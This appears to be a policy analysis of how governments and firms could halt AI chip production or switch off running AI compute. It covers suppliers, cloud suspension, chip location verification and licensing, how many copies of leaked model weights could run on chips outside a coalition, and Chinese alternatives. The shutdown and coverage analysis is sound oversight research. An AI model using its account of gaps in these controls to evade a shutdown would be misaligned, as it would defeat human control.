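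The chips still running would be a much smaller share of the stock that would have existed without the halt. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it would otherwise have kept tripling each year, the 82% still running after one year would be only 27% of the expected total (0.82 ÷ 3), and the 67% still running after two years would be about 7% (0.67 ÷ 9). In November 2026, Epoch AI found slower growth, with computing capacity up 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the one-year figure would be 31%.

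Rated speed may understate how much a halt would prevent. Epoch estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, accounting for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold over the same year. By that measure, a year-long halt would leave about 18% of the capacity otherwise expected. Stopping production therefore effectively restrains growth within a year or two, but does very little to stop an existing system.

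### Switching off running chips

A cloud firm can act directly on chips that are already running. To suspend an account, it revokes the customer's passwords and access keys, stops the customer's programs and blocks their network connections. The commands should take minutes, but finding the right accounts and deciding to act may take far longer. Suspension leaves the customer's files, including any model weights, in storage unless the firm deletes or isolates them. The chips remain available to other customers.

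A data centre's landlord can also intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation over suspected chip smuggling and denies wrongdoing. In April 2026 the landlord of its Malaysian data centre ended its contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for roughly 50,000 H100s. So a coalition may be able to cut off an unwilling chip owner through its landlord, although contracts and courts could slow this down.

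An orderly shutdown of a whole data centre lets programs save their work first and might take hours. An abrupt one is faster but risks losing data. Barnett treats powering off or physically disconnecting chips as a last resort for states that do not trust any subtler monitoring, because it also stops the chips' useful work.

Governments are starting to make cloud firms refuse particular customers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department enacted a rule that Eastland describes as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters large enough to train advanced models. Cloud firms must know who their customers are for such a rule to be enforced, and they would also need to know this for an emergency shutdown of a system running on rented computers.

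### Speed and the number of owners

The layer that can act fastest also has the most owners:

| Refusal | Time until a large effect | What falls | Fewest firms for 90% of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML stops selling EUV machines | Years | Growth in chip output | 1 |
| ASML stops servicing EUV machines | Probably months to a year | Chip output | 1 |
| TSMC stops packaging | Weeks | Deliveries of accelerators | 1 |
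| Designers stop deliveries | Weeks to six months | Growth in running chips | 3 or 4 |
| Owners power down | Minutes to days | Running chips | At least 10, probably many more |

The many small owners are a problem mainly when the aim is to switch off all the most capable systems, or when someone has copied the weights.

The five largest US owners could switch off about 71% of the world's AI computing power as soon as they agreed, without waiting for the other owners. The time needed to shut down the rest would depend on how many sites it occupies. About 3.3 million H100-equivalents belong to owners outside the big US companies and China. If these chips were in clusters of 1,000, there would be 3,300 sites, and 100 teams that each closed one a day would finish in 33 days. In clusters of 16, the limit in the draft treaty, there would be more than 200,000 sites, and the same teams would need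 over five years. Real clusters vary in size, so the teams could close the largest first and remove much of the computing power early.

A fast shutdown by the largest owners would lose its effect over time unless chip production also stopped. If the 29% outside their control tripled within a year, it would reach 87% of the original total. If production stopped and 20% were lost each year, it would shrink to 24% instead. The coalition would therefore need data-centre owners to shut down capacity on the first day and manufacturers to keep it from being replaced in the following years.

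### Chips that need permission to run

Controls built into chips could let a designer reach small owners without visiting them. The simplest control, location verification, only shows the designer or a government where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel.

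Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to pick out one building in an area with many data centres.

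Periodic authorization would let the designer stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. If licences lasted 30 days and renewal dates were spread evenly, a designer that stopped issuing them would disable half the chips within 15 days and all of them within 30. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a fault in the licensing system would also disable innocent customers' chips sooner.

Requiring chips to get authorization to run would greatly reduce the number of parties a coalition needs. Nvidia designed about two thirds of installed AI computing power, so if all its chips required authorization, it could stop a larger share than the three biggest owners together, including chips in small clusters that nobody had found. But the authorization system would be an attractive target for hackers, and owners would have a strong reason to defeat it.

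By December 2026, Congress had moved closer to requiring location checks, but not authorization. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote disabling. It gave the Commerce Department a year to write rules on reporting diverted chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had put the act into its annual defence bill, but the administration had not endorsed it.

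In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence package, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland says the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The requirement would not cover chips installed in the United States, where most AI computing power is.

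Nvidia has also moved towards tracking, which an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly infeasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. The software would let Nvidia verify chips' identities and locations during US government inspections. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties. Nvidia has not given a start date either.

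Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and could remove it, so it is far from a remote off switch. A chip that stopped reporting would at least give inspectors a reason to visit, but Tom's Hardware says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from all customers. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if each had the computing power of five H100s, together they would make up about 2.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

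Some older chips would remain outside these controls for years. The location method needs a chip that can prove its identity, which Transformer describes as a feature of modern GPUs. A licence check would probably have to be part of the chip's design to resist tampering, so chips sold without one would keep running when the designer stopped issuing licences. If every new chip had the check and the stock kept tripling each year, two thirds of installed computing power would be covered after one year and almost 90% after two. But uncovered chips would disappear only as they wore out, and if 20% did so each year, about two thirds would still be running after two years.

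## What the chips outside a coalition could run

A coalition that controlled 95% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have left the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s outside its control. OpenAI served about a billion users with slightly less than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents that December, and over the year OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to run models for customers and half for research.

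A coalition therefore needs to know how much computing power its share would leave over, and what that remainder could do.

### From shares to chips

The five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A coalition of only those five would have left 5.8 million outside it (0.29 × 20 million). Adding a year's sales at recent growth rates brings the world total to about 53 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's finding that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year gives almost the same figure (2.6 × 20 million = 52 million). If the five firms' share has not changed, about 15 million of the 53 million are outside the coalition, or three quarters of the world total a year earlier.

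Nobody could confirm from public data that a coalition held much more than 95% of chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a double-counting of Oracle's chips, an error as large as the 5% that such a coalition would leave outside. The estimate of chips smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, while a coalition with 99% of chips would have left only 200,000 outside.

The total covers only five designers' AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* excludes Nvidia's gaming cards and anything Nvidia sold before 2022. These omissions make little difference to a coalition aiming for 70%, but they could matter to one aiming for 99.9%.

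### Two servers for one copy

Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, at about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 of them. H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the text the model is processing and other temporary data.

This minimum is calculated from memory size, not measured on a running system. Giving quick answers to many users would require more chips. Storing the weights with half as many bits would reduce the file to 500 gigabytes, small enough for a single server, with some loss of quality. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their size, so those models may be larger or smaller than a terabyte.

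The table below assumes that each copy runs on 16 H100-equivalents, each with an H100's memory, and that the world total is 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

| Coalition's share | Remainder, end of 2025 | Remainder, end of 2026 | Copies the 2026 remainder could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 5.8 million | 15.4 million | 960,000 |
| 90% | 2 million | 5.3 million | 330,000 |
| 95% | 1 million | 2.7 million | 170,000 |
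| 99% | 200,000 | 530,000 | 33,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 53,000 | 3,300 |

A loaded copy can work on many requests at once, so there could be many more tasks under way than copies.

Training needs far more chips in one place. Barnett gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a leading model, and the largest sites already have more than that. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months. At 99% coverage, the 530,000 H100-equivalents left outside would be enough for five clusters of 100,000 if their owners combined them. If they were split into clusters of 1,000, they could not train a leading model by today's usual methods.

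Outsiders could more easily reproduce an old model than build a new one. Epoch estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But most of the computing OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A group that copied published methods could skip many of those experiments, while one trying to overtake the leaders would have to run its own.

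### Chips that exist and chips that are free

The figures in the table are upper limits, because most chips outside a coalition have owners who already use them for other work. A chip used to train a weather model or answer a bank's customers cannot run something else at full speed at the same time. In addition, between a fifth and two fifths of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running.

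There was little sign of spare capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% from the start of the year to May, according to Epoch AI.

A shutdown would make spare chips even scarcer. If the five hyperscalers switched off 71% of the world's computing power, their customers would look for replacements among the other 29%. Demand that had previously used the full supply would be almost three and a half times what remained (1 ÷ 0.29). Hospitals, banks and AI companies would bid against one another for the same chips.

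Scarcity is much less of an obstacle if a chip owner wants to run the model. A company or government that rejected the shutdown could stop its other work and give the model all its chips. The number of chips available outside the coalition therefore depends mostly on what their owners intend. All the chips outside a 95% coalition could hold about 170,000 copies of the model, but if only 5% of those chips were available, they could hold about 8,000.

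### Who holds the remainder

Owners other than the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese companies had about 3.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. They are a mixed group, and there is no full breakdown of their holdings. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes neoclouds as the most important part of the group. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are among the larger neoclouds, and there are at least dozens more. Other owners include businesses that want control over their data, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories, which use the chips for simulations as well as AI.

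These clusters vary widely in size. The table lists examples from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) and State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, and gives the number of copies each cluster could hold at 16 chips per copy.

| Cluster or owner | AI chips | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Cortex | About 66,000 H100-equivalents | 4,100 |
| Voltage Park, a neocloud | 24,000 | 1,500 |
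| JUPITER, a German supercomputer | 23,536 | 1,470 |
| Bruno, run by the French AI company Mistral | 13,800 | 860 |
| Yotta, an Indian cloud firm | 8,192 | 510 |
| Jean Zay, a French research computer | 1,456 | 91 |
| ASPIRE 2A+, a Singaporean research computer | 320 | 20 |

The top four each have more than 10,000 chips, Barnett's lower figure for training a leading model, and even the smallest could hold 20 copies of a finished model. All of these owners are public about their machines. Air Street Press notes that national research computers are especially easy to count, while private fleets are larger and harder to observe.

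Most of the world's chips do not appear in public lists. Air Street Press's index lists the locations of about 461,000 deployed chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its successor, the H200. Epoch AI's sales estimates total about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, so the index covers at most about one in eight. Many of the others are in hyperscalers' data centres, and a coalition that includes those firms would know about them. Inspectors would need more than public lists to find the rest.

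China's chips are less scattered. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000. In theory that is enough to train a model at the top of Barnett's range, so a coalition without China could not rely on the remaining chips being split into small clusters.

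Several governments are supporting large clusters. Air Street Press's index lists plans for up to 600,000 of Nvidia's newer chips at HUMAIN, a Saudi company, and 260,000 in a South Korean national programme. Across the index, owners had announced about 1.7 million of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips by July 2026 but had deployed only 100,000. Some of the planned clusters may never be built, but those that are could add a few very large sites to the chips outside a coalition.

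### Stockpiled, smuggled and resold chips

Sales figures give mixed evidence that Chinese companies hurried to buy chips before export controls took effect. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first controls, which the United States tightened in October 2023. In the quarter before that, H800 sales rose 76%, to about 57,000. H100 sales rose 72% in the same quarter, so the H800 increase may not reflect stockpiling.

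The H20, designed to comply with later rules, is a better candidate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025. About 144,000 of those were sold in 2024, including 49,000 in the last quarter, which leaves about 76,000 for the first few months of 2025. The increase is consistent with buying ahead of a ban, though ordinary growth could explain part of it. The figures don't show how many chips the buyers used and how many they kept in reserve.

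Measuring H20s in H100-equivalents greatly understates their usefulness to someone who already has a finished model. Each H20 is rated at only 15% of an H100, so China's 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s are about 1.5 million chips. Each has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than a standard H100. The earlier table's method, which uses rated speed, implies that these H20s could hold fewer than 14,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. Counting the actual chips gives over 90,000. The copies would do some tasks more slowly, but generating text depends heavily on memory speed, where the H20 is strong.

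Smuggled chips probably do not add to the world total, because Epoch AI counts chips when Nvidia first sells them. But smuggling makes the chips outside a coalition harder to find. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which would be about a fifth of the 3.3 million belonging to miscellaneous owners. Journalists and prosecutors have documented cases covering fewer than 300,000, and Epoch assumes these cases account for only about a quarter of the trade. Epoch's analysis of trade records found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

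Some of these chips are in small lots. Selling them inside China is legal, and American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers there in 2024. Many had only dozens of chips to offer each month, though several told reporters of orders for hundreds or thousands. Resale prices could be one and a half to two times what the server maker charged.

Ordinary second-hand sales could also weaken a coalition, even if no new chips were made. If the five hyperscalers sold a tenth of their chips to smaller firms, their share of the world's computing power would fall from 71% to 64%. Epoch estimates who owns chips mainly from the records of the companies that first sell them, so its figures could miss much of this resale. High rental prices for chips in 2026 gave the hyperscalers a reason to keep theirs, but a large new generation of chips could change that.

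### What older chips are worth

Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, is the best test of how long old chips remain useful. In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s (the A800 is the version for China). If a fifth wore out each year, about 400,000 would still work at the end of 2026. They would be rated at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of 1% of the world total.

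Researchers still use A100s. Air Street Press projects that about 15,300 AI papers will name the A100 in 2026, almost the same as in 2025 and more than the 9,800 that name the H100 or H200. Mentions of the older V100 fell by 34%. Papers appear some time after the experiments, so these counts may exaggerate current use. The index locates only 41,000 working A100s, about 4% of those sold since the start of 2022.

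Power and memory affect the value of old and restricted chips in different ways:

| Chip | Rated speed in H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent | Memory | Chips needed for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 1,270 watts | 40 or 80 GB | 25 or 13 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 2,670 watts | 96 GB | 11 |
| H100 | 1 | 700 watts | 80 GB | 13 |

An A100 uses about 80% more electricity than an H100 for the same rated computing, which encourages owners with a limited power supply to replace it with a newer chip. But once new chips stopped arriving, few owners would switch off a working A100 to save on electricity, because the electricity costs little compared with the chip. An A100 draws 400 watts, and the rest of the data centre roughly doubles that, so each chip accounts for about 7,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $700 a year for a chip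 that cost about $12,000.

Limited memory is a more serious problem. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so holding a terabyte of weights would take 42 of them, linked by connections much slower than those inside an AI server. Many owners of such cards run smaller models, but running a leading one would be slow and awkward.

### How better algorithms enlarge the remainder

The same chips can do more as researchers find ways to train models with less computing. Barnett's range for the yearly reduction in computing needed is 3-fold to 60-fold, which is wide enough to support very different conclusions about how long any given level of chip coverage would remain sufficient.

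An H100 at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so 10,000 of them would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. As algorithms improved, fewer chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time, and the next table shows how many.

| Years of progress | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
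| 1 | 3,300 | 170 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 41 | Less than 1 |

The 60-fold rate is hard to believe over several years, because after three years a single H100 could repeat the original four-month run in about five days. But even at the slow rate, a cluster the size of France's Jean Zay would be large enough to repeat the run after two years.

Barnett thinks limits based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Reducing the number of chips needed from 100,000 to one requires a 100,000-fold improvement, which takes ten and a half years at 3-fold a year and less than three at 60-fold. Reaching a consumer card would take somewhat longer, because it is slower than an H100.

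Chip failures do little to offset this. If production stopped and a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, 80% would be left after one year, but better algorithms would have cut the computing needed for each training run to a third. The surviving chips could then support 2.4 times as many runs as before (0.8 × 3). An algorithmic improvement of only 25% a year would cancel out the losses (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

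A shutdown might slow the research itself. If progress depends on the large experiments that take up most of OpenAI's research computing, switching off the leading laboratories' chips would remove one of the main causes of that progress. Researchers would still find ideas that need only small experiments unless governments also restricted research, as Barnett proposes. He admits that such a ban would be hard to verify.

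### The coverage each shutdown would need

To shut down one particular system whose weights have not leaked, the developer and its hosts must cover every machine that runs or stores the model, regardless of the world's total computing power. For OpenAI, those machines made up about 11% of the world's operating computing power at the end of 2025, plus the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. It is not known whether a copy exists anywhere else.

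If it does, a coalition can only limit the number of copies. Suppose it could tolerate N copies, each needing 16 H100-equivalents, and a fraction a of the remainder were available to run them. With a world total of S, the share it would need to control is

1 − 16N ÷ (a × S)

With S at 53 million, this gives:

| Copies the coalition could tolerate | All of the remainder available | 20% available | 5% available |
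|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 99.85% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 85% | 40% |

The five hyperscalers' 71% share would be enough only if the world could tolerate about 100,000 copies and no more than a tenth of the other 29% were available. Neither number is known, and the first depends on what the system can do. The world might manage 10,000 copies of a system that sends fraudulent emails, but even one copy of a system that can design a biological weapon might be too many.

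Five developers used only 38% of operating computing power at the end of 2025, so switching off just the most capable closed models might be easier. People outside the coalition could still run models that anyone can download, which have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Stopping those too would require the same things as stopping a leaked model, with the weights already on many people's computers.

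To prevent new training, a coalition has to cover the large clusters, and its share of all chips matters less. If training takes at least 10,000 chips, the coalition could ignore millions of chips in smaller clusters as long as nobody could combine them. Outside the five hyperscalers, it would need at least xAI, CoreWeave, Tesla, Voltage Park, Mistral, the operators of JUPITER and probably Huawei. Deutsche Telekom's cluster of 10,000 Blackwell chips in Munich would also be large enough. There are certainly others, since the public lists are incomplete.

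That threshold could fall quickly, depending on the speed of algorithmic progress and on distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate clusters. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on distributed training. If it worked well enough for a leading model, a coalition could no longer ignore small clusters and would need to keep the total number of chips outside its control below what one run requires. If a run required 10,000 chips out of a world total of 53 million, the coalition would need to cover 99.98% of them, far beyond what anyone can now measure.

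## How quickly alternative suppliers are growing

The growth of alternative chip suppliers in China matters far more to a coalition seeking an AI shutdown than growth among American allies. If Samsung could fully replace TSMC, the coalition would also have to include South Korea, which could order Samsung to join a halt. If a Chinese foundry could replace TSMC, the coalition would need Beijing's agreement, because China could otherwise keep supplying new chips.

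### Foundries in allied countries

TSMC's competitors have made technical progress while losing market share. Samsung and Intel both brought two-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung's was a phone processor and Intel's a laptop processor, both much smaller than AI accelerators and therefore less likely to contain a defect. Neither company has yet shown that it can make large accelerator dies at a reasonable cost.

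Figures from Counterpoint Research show how the foundry market has shifted:

| Foundry | Q2 2024 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 65% | 71% | 75% |
| Samsung | 10% | 8% | 6.4% |
| SMIC (China) | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Samsung's foundry business is still growing. The foundry market grew 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Samsung's share fell from about 7% to 6.4%, so its revenue must have risen by roughly a quarter (1.36 × 6.4 ÷ 7 = 1.24). Some of that increase came from higher prices. Intel mostly makes its own chips and does not appear among Counterpoint's leading foundries.

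Rapidus, which Japan's government helped to found in 2022, aims to mass-produce two-nanometre chips from 2027. It would be a second source only after that, and only if its yields were good enough.

All three companies need ASML's EUV machines. Samsung recently ordered about 20 for one new factory, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, and ASML makes only about 70 a year. The memory maker SK Hynix has committed 11.9 trillion won (about $8 billion) to EUV machines. As these companies expand, buyers get more choice of foundry, but a coalition that works through ASML would not need more members.

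### Other chip designers and clouds

Among Nvidia's competitors with good figures available, Google is growing fastest. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that they averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Amazon designs its own Trainium chips, and AMD sells accelerators to anyone who wants an alternative to Nvidia.

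A buyer that Nvidia refused could turn to one of these alternative suppliers, but they all use TSMC's factories, as Nvidia does. According to Epoch AI, AMD's MI450X, for example, stacks a die made with TSMC's two-nanometre process on one made with its three-nanometre process.

Neoclouds offer an alternative to the hyperscalers' data centres, though the two groups overlap. Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, and Meta has signed deals with CoreWeave and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. A developer that owns its chips can keep running its models even if every cloud firm suspends its account.

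| Alternative supplier | Whom it could replace | Whom it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Intel, Rapidus | TSMC as a maker of logic dies | ASML |
| Google, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia | TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers |
| Neoclouds | Hyperscalers | Mostly Nvidia, and all of Nvidia's suppliers |

Between 2024 and 2026 the number of chip designers and cloud providers grew, but the world became more dependent on TSMC. It became slightly easier for a coalition of allied governments to stop the supply of new chips, but harder to switch off installed ones, because more companies own them.

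### Publicly funded computing

Governments in Europe, the Gulf, India and Japan are paying for AI computers that they hope to control themselves, but nearly all the chips in them come from Nvidia.

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer uses Nvidia chips. The research centre that runs it could switch it off, and the German government could presumably order the centre to do so. The US government could stop replacement chips from reaching JUPITER but has no direct control over the building.

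HUMAIN, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. A Blackwell chip is rated at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the full plan would amount to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025. The United States can refuse to license the exports, but once the chips are running, a shutdown would need Saudi consent or some control built into the hardware.

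In India, the government subsidises time on chips owned by private cloud firms such as Yotta, whose cluster also uses Nvidia's hardware. Yotta can suspend a customer, and the Indian government could order it to. Japan's national AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, runs on Nvidia chips too. Unlike the others, Japan is also funding a leading-edge foundry, Rapidus, but it would still need ASML's machines.

Like Europe's planned gigafactories, these computers would still need replacement chips from Nvidia and TSMC. A coalition could therefore leave these governments out if it only wanted to stop the supply of new chips, but it would need all of them if it wanted to switch off every large data centre.

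### Chinese accelerators in units and in computing power

China is the only country with companies at nearly every stage of a separate supply chain. Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives figures from the market research firm IDC for AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. IDC published unit numbers for Nvidia, Huawei and the total. The other numbers below are IDC's percentages multiplied by the total.

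| Supplier | Chips shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | About 380,000 | 19% |
| Total | 2,008,000 | 100% |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more than before.

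In computing power rather than chip count, Huawei may have supplied anywhere from half as much as Nvidia to more than three times as much, because IDC did not specify which chips Nvidia sold. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, so the average Ascend's computing power is about 0.59 times that of one H100. At that rate, Huawei's 572,000 chips come to about 340,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips come to only about 100,000 if they were all H20s, the weak model designed for China, and 678,000 if they were all H200s, which have the same rated speed as an H100.

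The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers to have a smaller share, 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). It expects Chinese chip suppliers to have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to make up the remaining 23%. TrendForce's figures are a full-year forecast for servers, while IDC counted chips shipped in six months, so they could both be correct.

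Chinese suppliers can gain market share in China while losing it worldwide. Huawei's output in 2026 should be about 1.9 times its 2025 output of 800,000 chips. Its average chip has probably not become faster, since the new Ascend 950 has much smaller logic dies than the older 910C. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. On these figures, Huawei's share of the world's new computing power would fall by about a quarter (1.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.76) even as its share of the Chinese market rose.

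Epoch estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the top of its range. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times cites a similar figure from a Chinese think tank, which put China's share of the world's AI chip supply at 6% in the first half of 2026 and the American share at 94%. Those percentages are of market value, so they also depend on prices.

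### Whether the Chinese chips can train a leading model

Huawei's chips have been more successful at running models than at training them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch blames immature software, which probably also makes Huawei's chips slower in practice than their rated speed suggests.

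DeepSeek's next large model, V4, came out in preview in April 2026 with optimisations for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that some of the model's training was done on Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei did not say in its statement which one used its chips. Fine-tuning a model takes far less computing than the initial stage, in which it learns from trillions of words or word fragments. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

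Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. A version due at the end of 2026 links 8,192. The larger system cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so its performance depends on whether software can keep most communication between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge that performance.

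Huawei's Horinger data centre grew from about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch based this estimate on satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon opened a cluster that it says can hold over 100,000 domestic accelerator cards, though the number of cards alone is not enough to determine its computing power.

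Less is known about other Chinese sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) leaves China out of its chart of planned AI clusters because there is too little information, and it treats its figures for existing Chinese clusters as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which foreign cloud firms could cut off.

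### Fabrication without EUV

SMIC makes Huawei's newest logic dies with older DUV machines, whose light has a longer wavelength than EUV light and cannot print the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore uses multiple patterning, which forms one layer of the chip through several rounds of printing and etching. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei has filed patents on a four-step version. Each extra step adds time, expense and another chance of error.

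SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because SMIC's next process should improve density by only about 20%.

SMIC does not publish its yields, the proportion of dies that work. A standard simple model shows why they matter so much for AI chips. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square millimetre, the yield of a die with area A is

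e^(−DA)

Epoch offers an illustrative case in which 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Those chips measure 137 square millimetres, so D is about 0.0026. The same factory would then get these results from a standard 300-millimetre wafer, ignoring the space lost at the edge:

| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | About 360 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 mm² | 35% | About 62 |
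| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 mm² | 18% | About 19 |
| Largest practical die | 800 mm² | 12% | About 11 |

Each Huawei 910C uses two dies of 665 square millimetres, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950, which depends much more on SMIC, uses two dies of 400 square millimetres. In an illustrative calculation, the smaller size more than triples the number of working dies from each wafer, but each chip has less computing power.

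Even with poor yields, SMIC may have enough capacity to make far more Ascend chips than Huawei now produces. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 62 working dies per wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would yield about 45 million Ascend dies a year, enough for 22 million chips. Huawei could not have all of those wafers, because SMIC also has to serve phone makers, but Huawei's actual output of 1.5 million chips suggests that something other than wafer capacity is limiting production.

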